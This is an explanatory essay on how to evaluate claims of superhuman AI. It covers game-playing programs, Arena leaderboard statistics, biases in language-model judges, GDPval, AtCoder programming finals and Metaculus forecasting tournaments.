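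A second test partly dealt with this problem by seating one human at a time against five copies of Pluribus, so other people's mistakes could not explain the program's winnings. Two well-known professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands. They got $2,000 each, and whoever did better got another $2,000. On average they lost 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015.

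### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and sees only the backs of the opponent's. The game has no cards or dice, but attacking an unknown piece is a gamble, because the weaker piece comes off the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag.

In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash won 84 percent of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and reached the top three there. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) claims only that DeepNash played at the level of a human expert.

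In July 2025 a newer program, Ataraxos, played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer had won four world championships and had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the match. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reports that Samuel Sokota, Gabriele Farina and their colleagues published the result in *Nature* on 30 September 2026.

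With draws counted as half a point, Ataraxos scored 85 percent against perhaps the best player in the game's history. DeepNash's winning percentage was almost the same, but it came against a range of strong online players. A player only as strong as Ataraxos's opponent would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 attempts. Max Roelofs, a three-time runner-up at the world championship, says the risks players have to take usually keep the margins between top players very thin.

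The conditions also gave Niemeijer a chance to find weaknesses, because the series lasted three weeks and he knew that Ataraxos would not change its strategy between games. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Libratus, by contrast, was repaired every night.

Ataraxos also won 39 games and lost 2 against leading players at the Stratego world championship, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026). These games matter because Niemeijer could have been unusually weak against this program.

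Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, an estimate based on 2025 rental prices, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). Infobae reports that training took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, plus four days on four more for a network that estimates what the hidden pieces are. The developers estimate that repeating DeepNash's training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Because Ataraxos cost so little, other researchers can afford to train a similar program and look for flaws in it, though the low cost doesn't make the win more convincing.

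### Fast hands in StarCraft

A player gains little by moving quickly in poker or Stratego. But in StarCraft II both sides command their armies at the same time, so a player who gives faster and more accurate commands can win with a worse plan.

In January 2019, DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaStar had beaten two StarCraft II professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either opponent, but many players thought this comparison was misleading. Human counts include many repeated clicks that do nothing, while AlphaStar could save its actions for a battle and then issue precise commands at over 1,000 per minute. It could also take in every visible part of the map at once, without having to move the camera as a human does.

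DeepMind had prepared another version that had to use a camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game. That version had trained for less time, so its one loss doesn't show how much the wider view had helped the other versions.

For its next test, DeepMind changed the rules with advice from Wünsch. AlphaStar had to use a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. That limit is equivalent to 264 actions a minute, close to the old average, but the short window prevented long bursts. AlphaStar could still click more accurately than a human. The first matches were valid wins under terms that both professionals had accepted, but they were poor evidence of better strategy, which was what most people wanted to know about.

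### Above 99.8 percent of players

Under the new rules, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public ladder, which matches players of similar rating. It reached Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region, with all three of the game's armies. The final version won 61 of 90 games.

Smithsonian Magazine described AlphaStar as able to defeat 99.8 percent of StarCraft II players online. DeepMind had measured only that AlphaStar's rating was higher than theirs, and the program had played a tiny fraction of them. The best humans are in the remaining 0.2 percent, so in a field of 100,000 players, 200 people could still be better than AlphaStar. The ladder result is strong evidence that the program is superhuman in the weaker sense of being better than nearly all players, but it does not establish the strict sense. AlphaStar played anonymously, which kept opponents from treating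 it differently but also made it hard for anyone to study the program and prepare for a second game.

### The teams that kept winning

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, the program OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. A team only as strong as OG would win by that score a quarter of the time. OpenAI then let anyone play against the program online for several days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games.

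Play was more restricted than in ordinary Dota 2, because both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. The year before, OpenAI had raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds to address a complaint about its speed.

OpenAI Five lost 42 games to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. One team reportedly won ten games in a row. If every team had a 0.6 percent chance of winning each game, the chance of winning two given games in a row would be about 1 in 30,000. The repeat winners must have been much better than the average opponent or have found a weakness that the program could not fix because it did not learn between games.

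The 99.4 percent average mostly reflects games against ordinary opponents. To measure the program against the repeat winners, OpenAI would have had to invite them back for a long series.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports results from both a public ladder and long matches of this kind. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players spread armies across a partly hidden map. The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, and it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. An equal player would win 32 or more games out of 50 about 3 percent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the shorter match and a practically impossible one for the longer match.

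## Language models ranked by votes and expert comparisons

Language models have ratings that look like chess ratings. The best known come from Arena, a website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Its ratings use the chess formula, but a visitor decides each "battle" by saying which of two answers he or she prefers, whereas a chess game ends in checkmate.

### From a vote to a rating

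On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request, such as one for a polite letter asking a landlord to return a deposit (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The site shows answers from two models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The researchers leave out conversations that mention the name of a model or its maker.

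Suppose the two models were Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had ratings of 1,527 and 1,501 in late November 2026. Under the Elo formula, this 26-point gap means a 54 percent chance that the visitor will prefer Gemini's letter. If he prefers Claude's, Claude gets a win, as it would for winning a chess game. Nobody checks whether the letter cites the right law or whether the landlord pays. Another visitor might have preferred the other letter, and her vote would have counted just as much.

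At first the operators updated the ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games. They now fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. Recent games matter more in chess because players can improve, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so there is no reason to give recent votes more weight.

The site also shows some pairs of models more often than others, because models of similar strength need more votes to separate them. The fit weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that the site would show that pair, so the result estimates what would have happened if every pair had met equally often. The weighting matters because the choice of who plays whom can change Elo ratings, as Hamilton and colleagues proved.

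A tie counts as half a win for each model, and so does a vote of "both are bad". Two useless answers therefore affect the ratings in the same way as two excellent ones. A high rating shows only that voters prefer a model's answers to those of other models, not that the answers are good.

A model's arena rating also doesn't show how it compares with people, because the arena ranks only models. Chess engines have played a few games against humans, which connect their ratings to human ones. The arena has no letters written by lawyers to compare with the models' letters, so even a lead of 1,000 points over every other model would not be evidence of superhuman letter writing.

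The votes mostly concern short exchanges. The first 243,000 or so conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and the average answer was around 200 words (about 270 tokens). Chiang and colleagues found that the visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This suggests that most visitors vote sensibly, although the experts were also giving opinions.

### The arena in November 2026

The site had received about 240,000 votes by January 2024. By November 2026, one model alone had more than 84,000. The table shows some of the general text ratings for 23 to 29 November from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

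| Place | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,109 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

The order at the top is less certain than the table suggests. Under the ranking rule that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model drops a place only for each rival whose whole interval lies above its own, so the first four models share first place. The differences in score are also small. Kimi K3, a Chinese model in 22nd place with 1,488 points, would be expected to win about 44 percent of its votes against the leader.

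Nine months after its release in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was level with Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2, which had 1,502 points. On a separate board for building web pages, Fable 5.2 was first with 1,822 points, 77 ahead of tenth place, and Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten. Perhaps voters can no longer see much difference between the best models in ordinary conversation, but can still see that one web page works and another doesn't. IT之家 warns readers not to compare scores from different boards. Fable 5.2's 1,822 points, for example, don't mean that it is better at web pages than Gemini 4 Carbon is at conversation.

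The site also has boards for tasks such as searching the web and acting as an agent, which means using software tools to carry out a job in many steps. The agent board uses percentages instead of Elo-type ratings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the operators changed how they calculate one of these measures in October 2026 and renamed it Bash Reliability.

Voters' standards may also change over time, unlike the standard for winning a game of Go. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses arena votes to study whether people have become harder to please. The site is suitable because many of its models are fixed versions that a changing public has judged for months. If standards have risen, the ratings may hardly move, because the same voter judges both answers in a battle. The change would appear mainly in the number of "both are bad" votes.

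### Long answers and bold type

A voter who likes long, neatly formatted answers will reward a model for producing them, even if their content is no better. In August 2024 the operators, then part of the research organisation LMSYS (2024), introduced a correction called style control, which accounts for the length of each answer and the number of headers, bold phrases and lists.

The correction adds style to the Bradley–Terry fit:

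log odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + b × (style of A − style of B)

The style part has four terms, one for each feature, and the fit estimates a separate b for each from the votes. It can do this because the same model gives longer answers to some requests than to others. If a model does better against the same rivals when its answer is the longer one, the fit attributes that part of its success to length.

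Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 64 percent of the time, which puts A 100 points ahead. If the fit attributes 60 of those points to A's longer answers, the corrected lead is 40 points, and A would win 56 percent of votes if both models wrote in the same style. LMSYS found that length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, small models with a chatty style, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The operators later made the corrected ranking the default.

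The correction treats voters' preference for longer answers as a taste for length, an assumption that can't be confirmed from the votes. A longer answer may cover a case that the shorter one left out, and if voters reward it for that, the correction removes some of the reward. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the same point about language models used as judges: comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of an answer from a judge's taste in presentation, so any correction depends on a further assumption. The corrected ratings are probably fairer to models that write briefly, but they are still estimates of what voters like.

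### Private tests before release

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the arena of favouring a few large companies. They examined about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. Their main complaint was that some providers could test many versions of a model privately, then publish the best version's score and withdraw the rest. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month or so before it released Llama 4.

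Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models, and each score has a margin of error of 10 points, as Gemini 4 Carbon's does. The highest score will typically be about 10 points too high by luck. An error of 10 points is small in chess, but it is more than the gap between first and second place among language models in November 2026.

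If the versions differ, the company also learns which style voters prefer. Meta, for example, reached second place in the arena with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked far lower when the operators added it.

Singh and colleagues also found that the arena's data went mostly to large companies. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of it and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures with different shares of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of requests taken from the arena, rose from 23.5 percent with no arena data to 49.9 percent when arena data made up 70 percent of the mixture. A language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so this experiment doesn't directly show how much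 the model would have gained with human voters.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing in battles, though the operators had officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing old models weakens the links between the remaining ones, and the kinds of requests change over time. A model that left early was therefore rated on different opponents and questions from the models it is ranked against.

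The operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading analysis. They said any provider could submit models for private testing, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't use.

The reply about equal access addresses the complaint of favouritism but not the statistical complaint, because the best of 27 scores is too high on average even if every company is free to test 27 models. New votes after the release gradually correct the part of the excess that was luck, provided the released model is the one that was tested. They don't correct for tuning a model to voters' tastes, because the new voters have much the same tastes.

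Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a company with its own models in the arena, and they say their experience submitting one prompted the study. This gives them a stake in the outcome, but much of their evidence comes from data that others could check. Their first recommendation was that the arena permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, just as a chess player's losses stay on her record.

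### Language models as judges

Human votes are slow to collect, so many developers use another language model to choose the better answer. This costs far less, and it removes human judgment from the test. The judging model may favor certain kinds of answers, and its makers may not know which.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve such judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a trained annotator had chosen the better answer overall and on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety. The judges had to choose the better answer on the same criteria.

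The researchers measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. With two equally likely choices, chance gives 50 percent agreement, so a kappa of 0.28 means agreeing 64 percent of the time and a kappa of 0.46 means 73 percent. The five best-scoring judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had an average kappa of 0.28 with the humans and 0.46 with each other.

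The judges may share mistakes. When one of the five disagreed with the human, another also disagreed on 69 percent of those pairs, compared with 38 percent of all pairs. A panel is useful when its members make different mistakes, but here a majority vote of all five was slightly worse than the best judge alone.

Only one person labeled each pair, with a reviewer checking the work, so some of the "mistakes" may be the annotator's. Five good judges would also agree with each other more than with an annotator who sometimes chose oddly, and they would all appear to be wrong on the same pairs. Without a second annotator for each pair, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the annotator's mistakes.

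Other results from the same study are harder to explain that way. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than the humans did. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the judges kept their verdict only 65 percent of the time on average, though the best ones did so 87 percent of the time. In nine of twelve pairings between a judge and a related model, the judge favoured that model by 5 to 11 percentage points.

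Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found the same favouritism, worth 3.4 to 8.4 points, among four families of open models. They compared different judges on answers from the same family, since a judge from a strong family might otherwise prefer its relatives' answers simply because they are better. When the order of the answers changed, 55.4 percent of verdicts reversed. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half the time, so position must have decided many of the verdicts.

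A small preference for one position can matter even when the judge is otherwise reasonable. If a judge picks whichever of two equally good texts comes first 58 percent of the time, the bias is equivalent to a lead of 56 points under the Elo formula, more than twice the gap between first and tenth place in the arena. Testers can cancel the average effect by showing every pair in both orders, just as chess players alternate colours. But if the verdict changes with the order, the pair provides almost no evidence about which text is better.

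A test with a model judge can still include human writing. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, Draxler, Geyer and colleagues (2026) had Microsoft's model Phi-4 compare continuations of web documents' openings. They included the real continuations, which scored higher than every model in the test. The models were fairly small and not trained as assistants, and the human texts were ordinary educational web pages, so the result is little evidence about the best models or the best writers. But it shows that a human competitor is easy enough to add to such a ranking when the task is to write 128 tokens.

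Model judges that often disagree with human voters on single battles can still produce a similar ranking. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight model judges each decide about 25,000 arena battles among 55 models. The judges' kappa with the human voters was only about 0.15 to 0.23, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. Each model appeared in about 900 battles, so many of the disagreements cancelled out.

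The judges' ratings were less accurate about the gaps between models than about their order. They differed from the human ratings by 28 to 63 points on average, overrating strong models and underrating weak ones. Kargi and Salinas traced this to counting narrow and clear preferences as equal wins. When they used the size of the judge's preference to estimate a probability of winning, they could reduce the average error to 17.9 points. This made the judges better at predicting human votes, but not necessarily at finding the better answer.

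The human ranking is also easier to reproduce when the models differ widely. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied 22 models of roughly the same period using a common shortcut, comparing every model with one fixed opponent instead of with all the others. With one judge, the resulting ranking ordered about 74 percent of model pairs the same way as the arena, averaged over the possible opponents. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst choice of opponent because it beat all the others on about two-thirds of the requests, and those requests couldn't show which of the losers was better.

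The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of opponent. Kargi and Salinas give the example of Gemini 2.5 on ArenaHard, whose win rate is 79 percent with one judge and 49 percent with another, which moves it from second place to eighth. The published margins of error are only about 2 percentage points because they account for sampling error but not for differences between judges.

### Professionals against models

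Testing whether a model works better than people requires comparing its work with theirs. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, does this for 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors, from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task included any files it required and the professional's own finished work, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

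Models then did the same tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with the human's, without knowing which was which, and said which was better or whether they were equally good. The main published results used 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation.

In September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored 38.8 percent. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

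These scores count a tie as a full success, so a model equal to a professional would score above 50 percent if there were any ties. If graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties, for example, the model would win 40 percent, tie 20 percent and score 60 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 lost more than half its comparisons, so it was still behind the professionals. GPT-5.4 lost only 17 percent, so it won more often than it lost unless about two-thirds or more of its comparisons were ties.

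These expert comparisons are much better evidence about human ability than an arena rating, but they support only the weaker sense of "superhuman". The human in each comparison was one experienced professional, not the best in the occupation. A lawyer with 14 years' experience is closer in standing to Fan Hui than to Ke Jie. The professionals also weren't competing against an opponent when they produced their work, whereas Lee Sedol was playing for a million dollars. They got no second attempt after seeing what the model could do.

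The tasks in *GDPval* cover only part of each job. A professional had already worked out what the client needed and collected the files, so the model received a clear written request. A real client might change her mind halfway through or leave out an essential document. *GDPval* can show that a model writes a better brief than a lawyer from given instructions, but not that it would do the whole job better.

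Two human expert graders gave matching verdicts 71 percent of the time. By the reasoning of Xu and colleagues, graders who agree that often can be right in at most about 84 percent of cases on average, assuming that there is a right answer. So a model whose work was better on every task might still lose about one comparison in six. Once scores reach the 80s, the score alone doesn't show whether the remaining losses are failures by the model or errors by the graders.

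Random errors like these pull a score towards the middle, which makes a strong model look weaker. A preference that graders share instead favours the models that satisfy it. If most graders are impressed by attractive slides, a model that designs good slides gains on every task that includes some. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that Claude did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at accuracy. A client may reasonably want both, but an expert who reviews the work for an hour will notice the layout more easily than a wrong figure deep in a spreadsheet.

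OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which agreed with the human experts 66 percent of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which a model judge compares the models' work and an Elo-type rating summarises the results. This version is cheap enough to repeat for every new model, but it leaves out the professionals, so its ratings again compare models only with other models.

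### When the work is better than the grader's

When a grader chooses a model's work that is better than anything the grader could produce, the choice shows at least that the work looked better to someone with the grader's knowledge in the time available. It is evidence that the work really is better only if the grader can recognise quality that he or she can't produce.

A good reply to this worry is that judging is often easier than producing. In *GDPval*, a task took the professional nearly seven hours on average, while Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that reviewing a result took under two hours. An engineer who would never have thought of a simpler bracket can still calculate whether it will carry the load. To support a claim of superhuman work, graders only have to recognize reliably that the model's work is better than the best human's, without measuring how much better it is.

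The reply is weaker when the important question is what the product leaves out than when quality is visible in the product itself. A lawyer can look up every case that a brief cites and find an invented one in a few minutes. But to find out whether the brief has missed the one case that would decide the matter, she may have to redo the research, and then judging the brief takes as long as producing it. If no human lawyer would have found that case, she will not mark down the human's brief for omitting it, and she may not understand why the model's brief spends two pages on it.

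Annotators in *PRIMEAPE* called 72 percent of pairs a tie on truthfulness but only 14 percent a tie overall, so in most cases they chose a winner for reasons other than truth. That is reasonable when both answers are true, and Mikhailov and colleagues had deliberately picked requests that need no special expertise. On harder requests, a grader might also call two answers equally truthful because she can't find the error in one of them, and then choose the one that reads better.

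Asking judges for reasons doesn't solve this. When model judges in the same study disagreed with the human, people who read only the judge's explanation could tell which answer it favoured 87 percent of the time. The explanations clearly supported the verdicts, whether or not the verdicts were right. Some researchers hope to help human graders by having two systems argue in front of them, but the grader still decides which one wins.

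In Go, a match could replace expert opinion. The top players who judged AlphaGo by its moves against Fan Hui had more relevant expertise than almost any grader of a language model, and in Go too, recognising a good move is easier than finding one. But nobody had to rely on their judgment for long, because Lee Sedol then played the program. Following a case to court could provide a similar check on graders' opinions of a legal brief, but each outcome would also depend on the judge, the opposing lawyer and the facts, so it would take a great many cases to show which brief was better.

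## Programming and forecasting contests

Language models have competed against strong humans in programming and forecasting contests, neither of which relies on people to rate the answers. A computer runs and scores each entrant's program in a programming contest, while forecasts are compared with what happens.

### How a computer scores a programmer

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites about a dozen of the world's strongest contestants to each division of its annual World Tour Finals in Tokyo. The two divisions are for algorithm problems and heuristic problems.

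Algorithm problems have exact answers, and the hard part is finding a method that reaches them quickly. A simple example is finding the shortest route between two towns on a map with 200,000 roads. Contestants submit a program, and AtCoder's computers run it on hidden test inputs. The program earns the problem's points only if it gets every test right within the time limit. Passing doesn't prove that the program would work on every possible input, but all contestants face the same tests.

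The heuristic division has a single problem, and any computer would take far too long to find the best possible answer. Planning routes for a hundred delivery vans is one example of such a problem. A formula gives more points for better answers, such as shorter routes, and contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the ranking during the contest is provisional. AtCoder then runs each contestant's last submission on new inputs, so nobody can win by tuning a program to the earlier inputs.

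### Second place in 2025

OpenAI sponsored AtCoder's 2025 finals and entered a model in an exhibition match in the heuristic division. The contest lasted ten hours. AtCoder had chosen the human finalists from its 2024 ranking (AtCoder, 2025).

The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, won with 1,812,272,558,909 points. OpenAI's model came second with 1,654,675,725,406, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model had led for most of the day and finished ahead of the other 11 humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

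The model worked without human help, under the same conditions as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes the model as specially adapted, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI says it did not train its systems for particular contests.

The size of Psyho's 9.5 percent lead depends on the scoring formula for that problem, so it doesn't mean that he was 9.5 percent better. The contest also had only one problem. Testing each program on many inputs reduces the effect of luck, but a different problem might have suited the model better or worse.

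### First place in both divisions

Understanding AI reports that the organisers chose a heuristic problem for 2026 that was designed to help the humans. The contest ran over two days, with no submissions overnight. OpenAI's system won easily. Psyho guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. The result alone shows who won, so his expert opinion bears only on the size of the win.

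The algorithm division followed the next day, with twelve human finalists and a seven-hour limit. OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter this division a year earlier.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
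| E | 2,500 | Solved last | Not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

No human solved C or E, so the best human's 4,300 points must have come from A, B and D. If the twelve finalists had combined their solutions at the end, they would therefore still have scored only 4,300 points, though they might have solved more by working as a team from the start.

First place alone would be weak evidence, since each of 13 equally good contestants has a 1 in 13 chance of winning. But a contestant no better than the other twelve would be very unlikely to solve two problems that all of them missed.

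Two hours in, the system had made several failed attempts at problems D and E, while no human had yet solved more than one problem. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), each wrong attempt adds a five-minute penalty, but penalties only separate contestants with equal points, so the failed attempts didn't lower the system's placing.

Borys Minaiev, a former world champion in university programming who works at OpenAI, said that D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved everything in under an hour. It could have seen solutions to those earlier problems during training, but not to the new ones, and it had no internet access.

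### The terms of the match

Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week, with a small harness, software that lets the model use more computing on a problem. The Decoder does not report how much computing the system used. Each human worked alone for seven hours, while the system may have worked on many attempts at the same time.

The contest limited time but not computing, so the system won under the agreed terms. But the result doesn't show how much the win cost, or whether a customer using GPT-5.6 normally could repeat it. Such details may matter, since AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish halved after DeepMind changed several match conditions.

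OpenAI again sponsored the event in which it competed. This is less worrying than it would be in a contest scored by judges, because hidden tests run by AtCoder decided the result. AtCoder also held an open contest with the same problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026) lists maroonrk as the problem writer.

The finalists had a financial incentive to try hard, since first place was worth 1,000,000 yen and a human who took it by beating the AI would have received another 600,000 yen. The organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

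The AtCoder result is stronger evidence than OpenAI's earlier successes in programming contests because of who the opponents were. At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, OpenAI's system ranked behind only five of 330 human participants, a year after finishing around the middle of the field. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a contest for university students, it solved all twelve problems, including one that no human team solved, which would have put it first. AtCoder's finalists come from the top of a ranking open to everyone, although other strong programmers may not enter such contests.

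The AtCoder wins are good evidence that OpenAI's system is superhuman at contest programming, given several hours and an unknown amount of computing. They are weaker evidence of its ability in other kinds of programming. Psyho explained that AtCoder's algorithm problems require a lot of thinking but are relatively easy to turn into code. Each problem also comes with a clear statement and a test for the answer, while an employed programmer may have to work out what a customer wants and change a large program that other people wrote.

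### Scoring a probability

Questions in forecasting contests can cover almost anything that will happen soon, from elections to petrol prices. Entrants give a probability for each possible outcome. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, because a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain may have been correct even if the day stays dry.

The organisers therefore use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating her true belief. One such rule is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

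(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

Suppose the real chance of rain is 70 percent. Ana says 70 percent and Ben says 90.

| | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| It stays dry | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| Average over many such days | 0.21 | 0.25 |

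Ben gets the better score on seven days out of ten, but he loses so much on the other three that Ana does better on average. If c is the real chance of the event, the average score works out as

c(1 − c) + (p − c)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The second part penalizes a wrong probability and is zero only when p equals c.

A rule that simply measured the distance between p and o would not be proper. Ana would average 0.42 by honestly saying 70 percent and 0.30 by claiming to be certain of rain, so the rule would reward her for exaggerating.

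Even with a proper rule, a contest needs many questions. To have about an 80 percent chance of showing that Ana is better than Ben, at the standard of proof used in the earlier examples, it would need about 165 questions like this one. If Ben said 80 percent instead of 90, it would need about 660. Poker researchers can subtract much of the luck from their results because they know the odds of every card, but nobody knows the real odds of an election result.

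### Metaculus's head-to-head score

An entrant who answers only easy questions will get a good Brier score. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids this problem by comparing two sides on the same questions. Its head-to-head score for each question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. Zero means that the two sides did equally well, and a positive score means that the bots did better.

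If the professionals give an event a 70 percent chance and the bots give it 60 percent, the bots score about −15 if the event happens and +29 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 70 percent, the bots lose about 2 points per question on average.

This rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If the professionals give an event a 10 percent chance, the bots give it 1 percent, and the event happens, the bots score −230 on that question. Over 99 questions, that one mistake lowers their average by 2.3 points.

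### Ten professionals against ten bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has used this score in tournaments that compare AI forecasters with a team of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Developers enter their own bots, which search for news, query one or more language models and combine the answers. The tournaments are now part of FutureEval, which also ranks language models that are all given a standard prompt.

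In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave 173 bots and ten professional forecasters the same 99 questions. One question was what the average American petrol price would be in April. The professionals had three days to answer each question, and the bots had the last hour and a half of those three days. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

Metaculus picked the ten bots for the team by their results on questions other than the shared ones. Picking the ten with the best scores on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on them. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

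| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' typical probability for what happened, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% lower |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
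| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

The last column converts the average score back into a ratio of probabilities. The summer 2026 interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports for the gap. Two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart 93.5 percent of the time.

The professionals have scored higher in every season, but neither 2026 result shows that they were better than the bots or that the teams were equal. In summer, either team could have been 6 points better. The improvement since 2025 is much clearer, because a gap of 20 points lies far outside both 2026 intervals.

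Proving a gap as small as the one in spring would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 seasons of the same size. The number of independent questions may also be smaller than the number asked, because one event can decide several of them. For example, a war that raises oil prices could settle questions about petrol, inflation and elections. Metaculus gives such questions less weight in the bots' own tournament, but it counted all 99 shared questions equally.

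In spring the professionals beat the bots on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, which brought the averages close together. The 64 percent isn't evidence that the professionals were better forecasters, because Ben also beats Ana on most questions without being the better forecaster.

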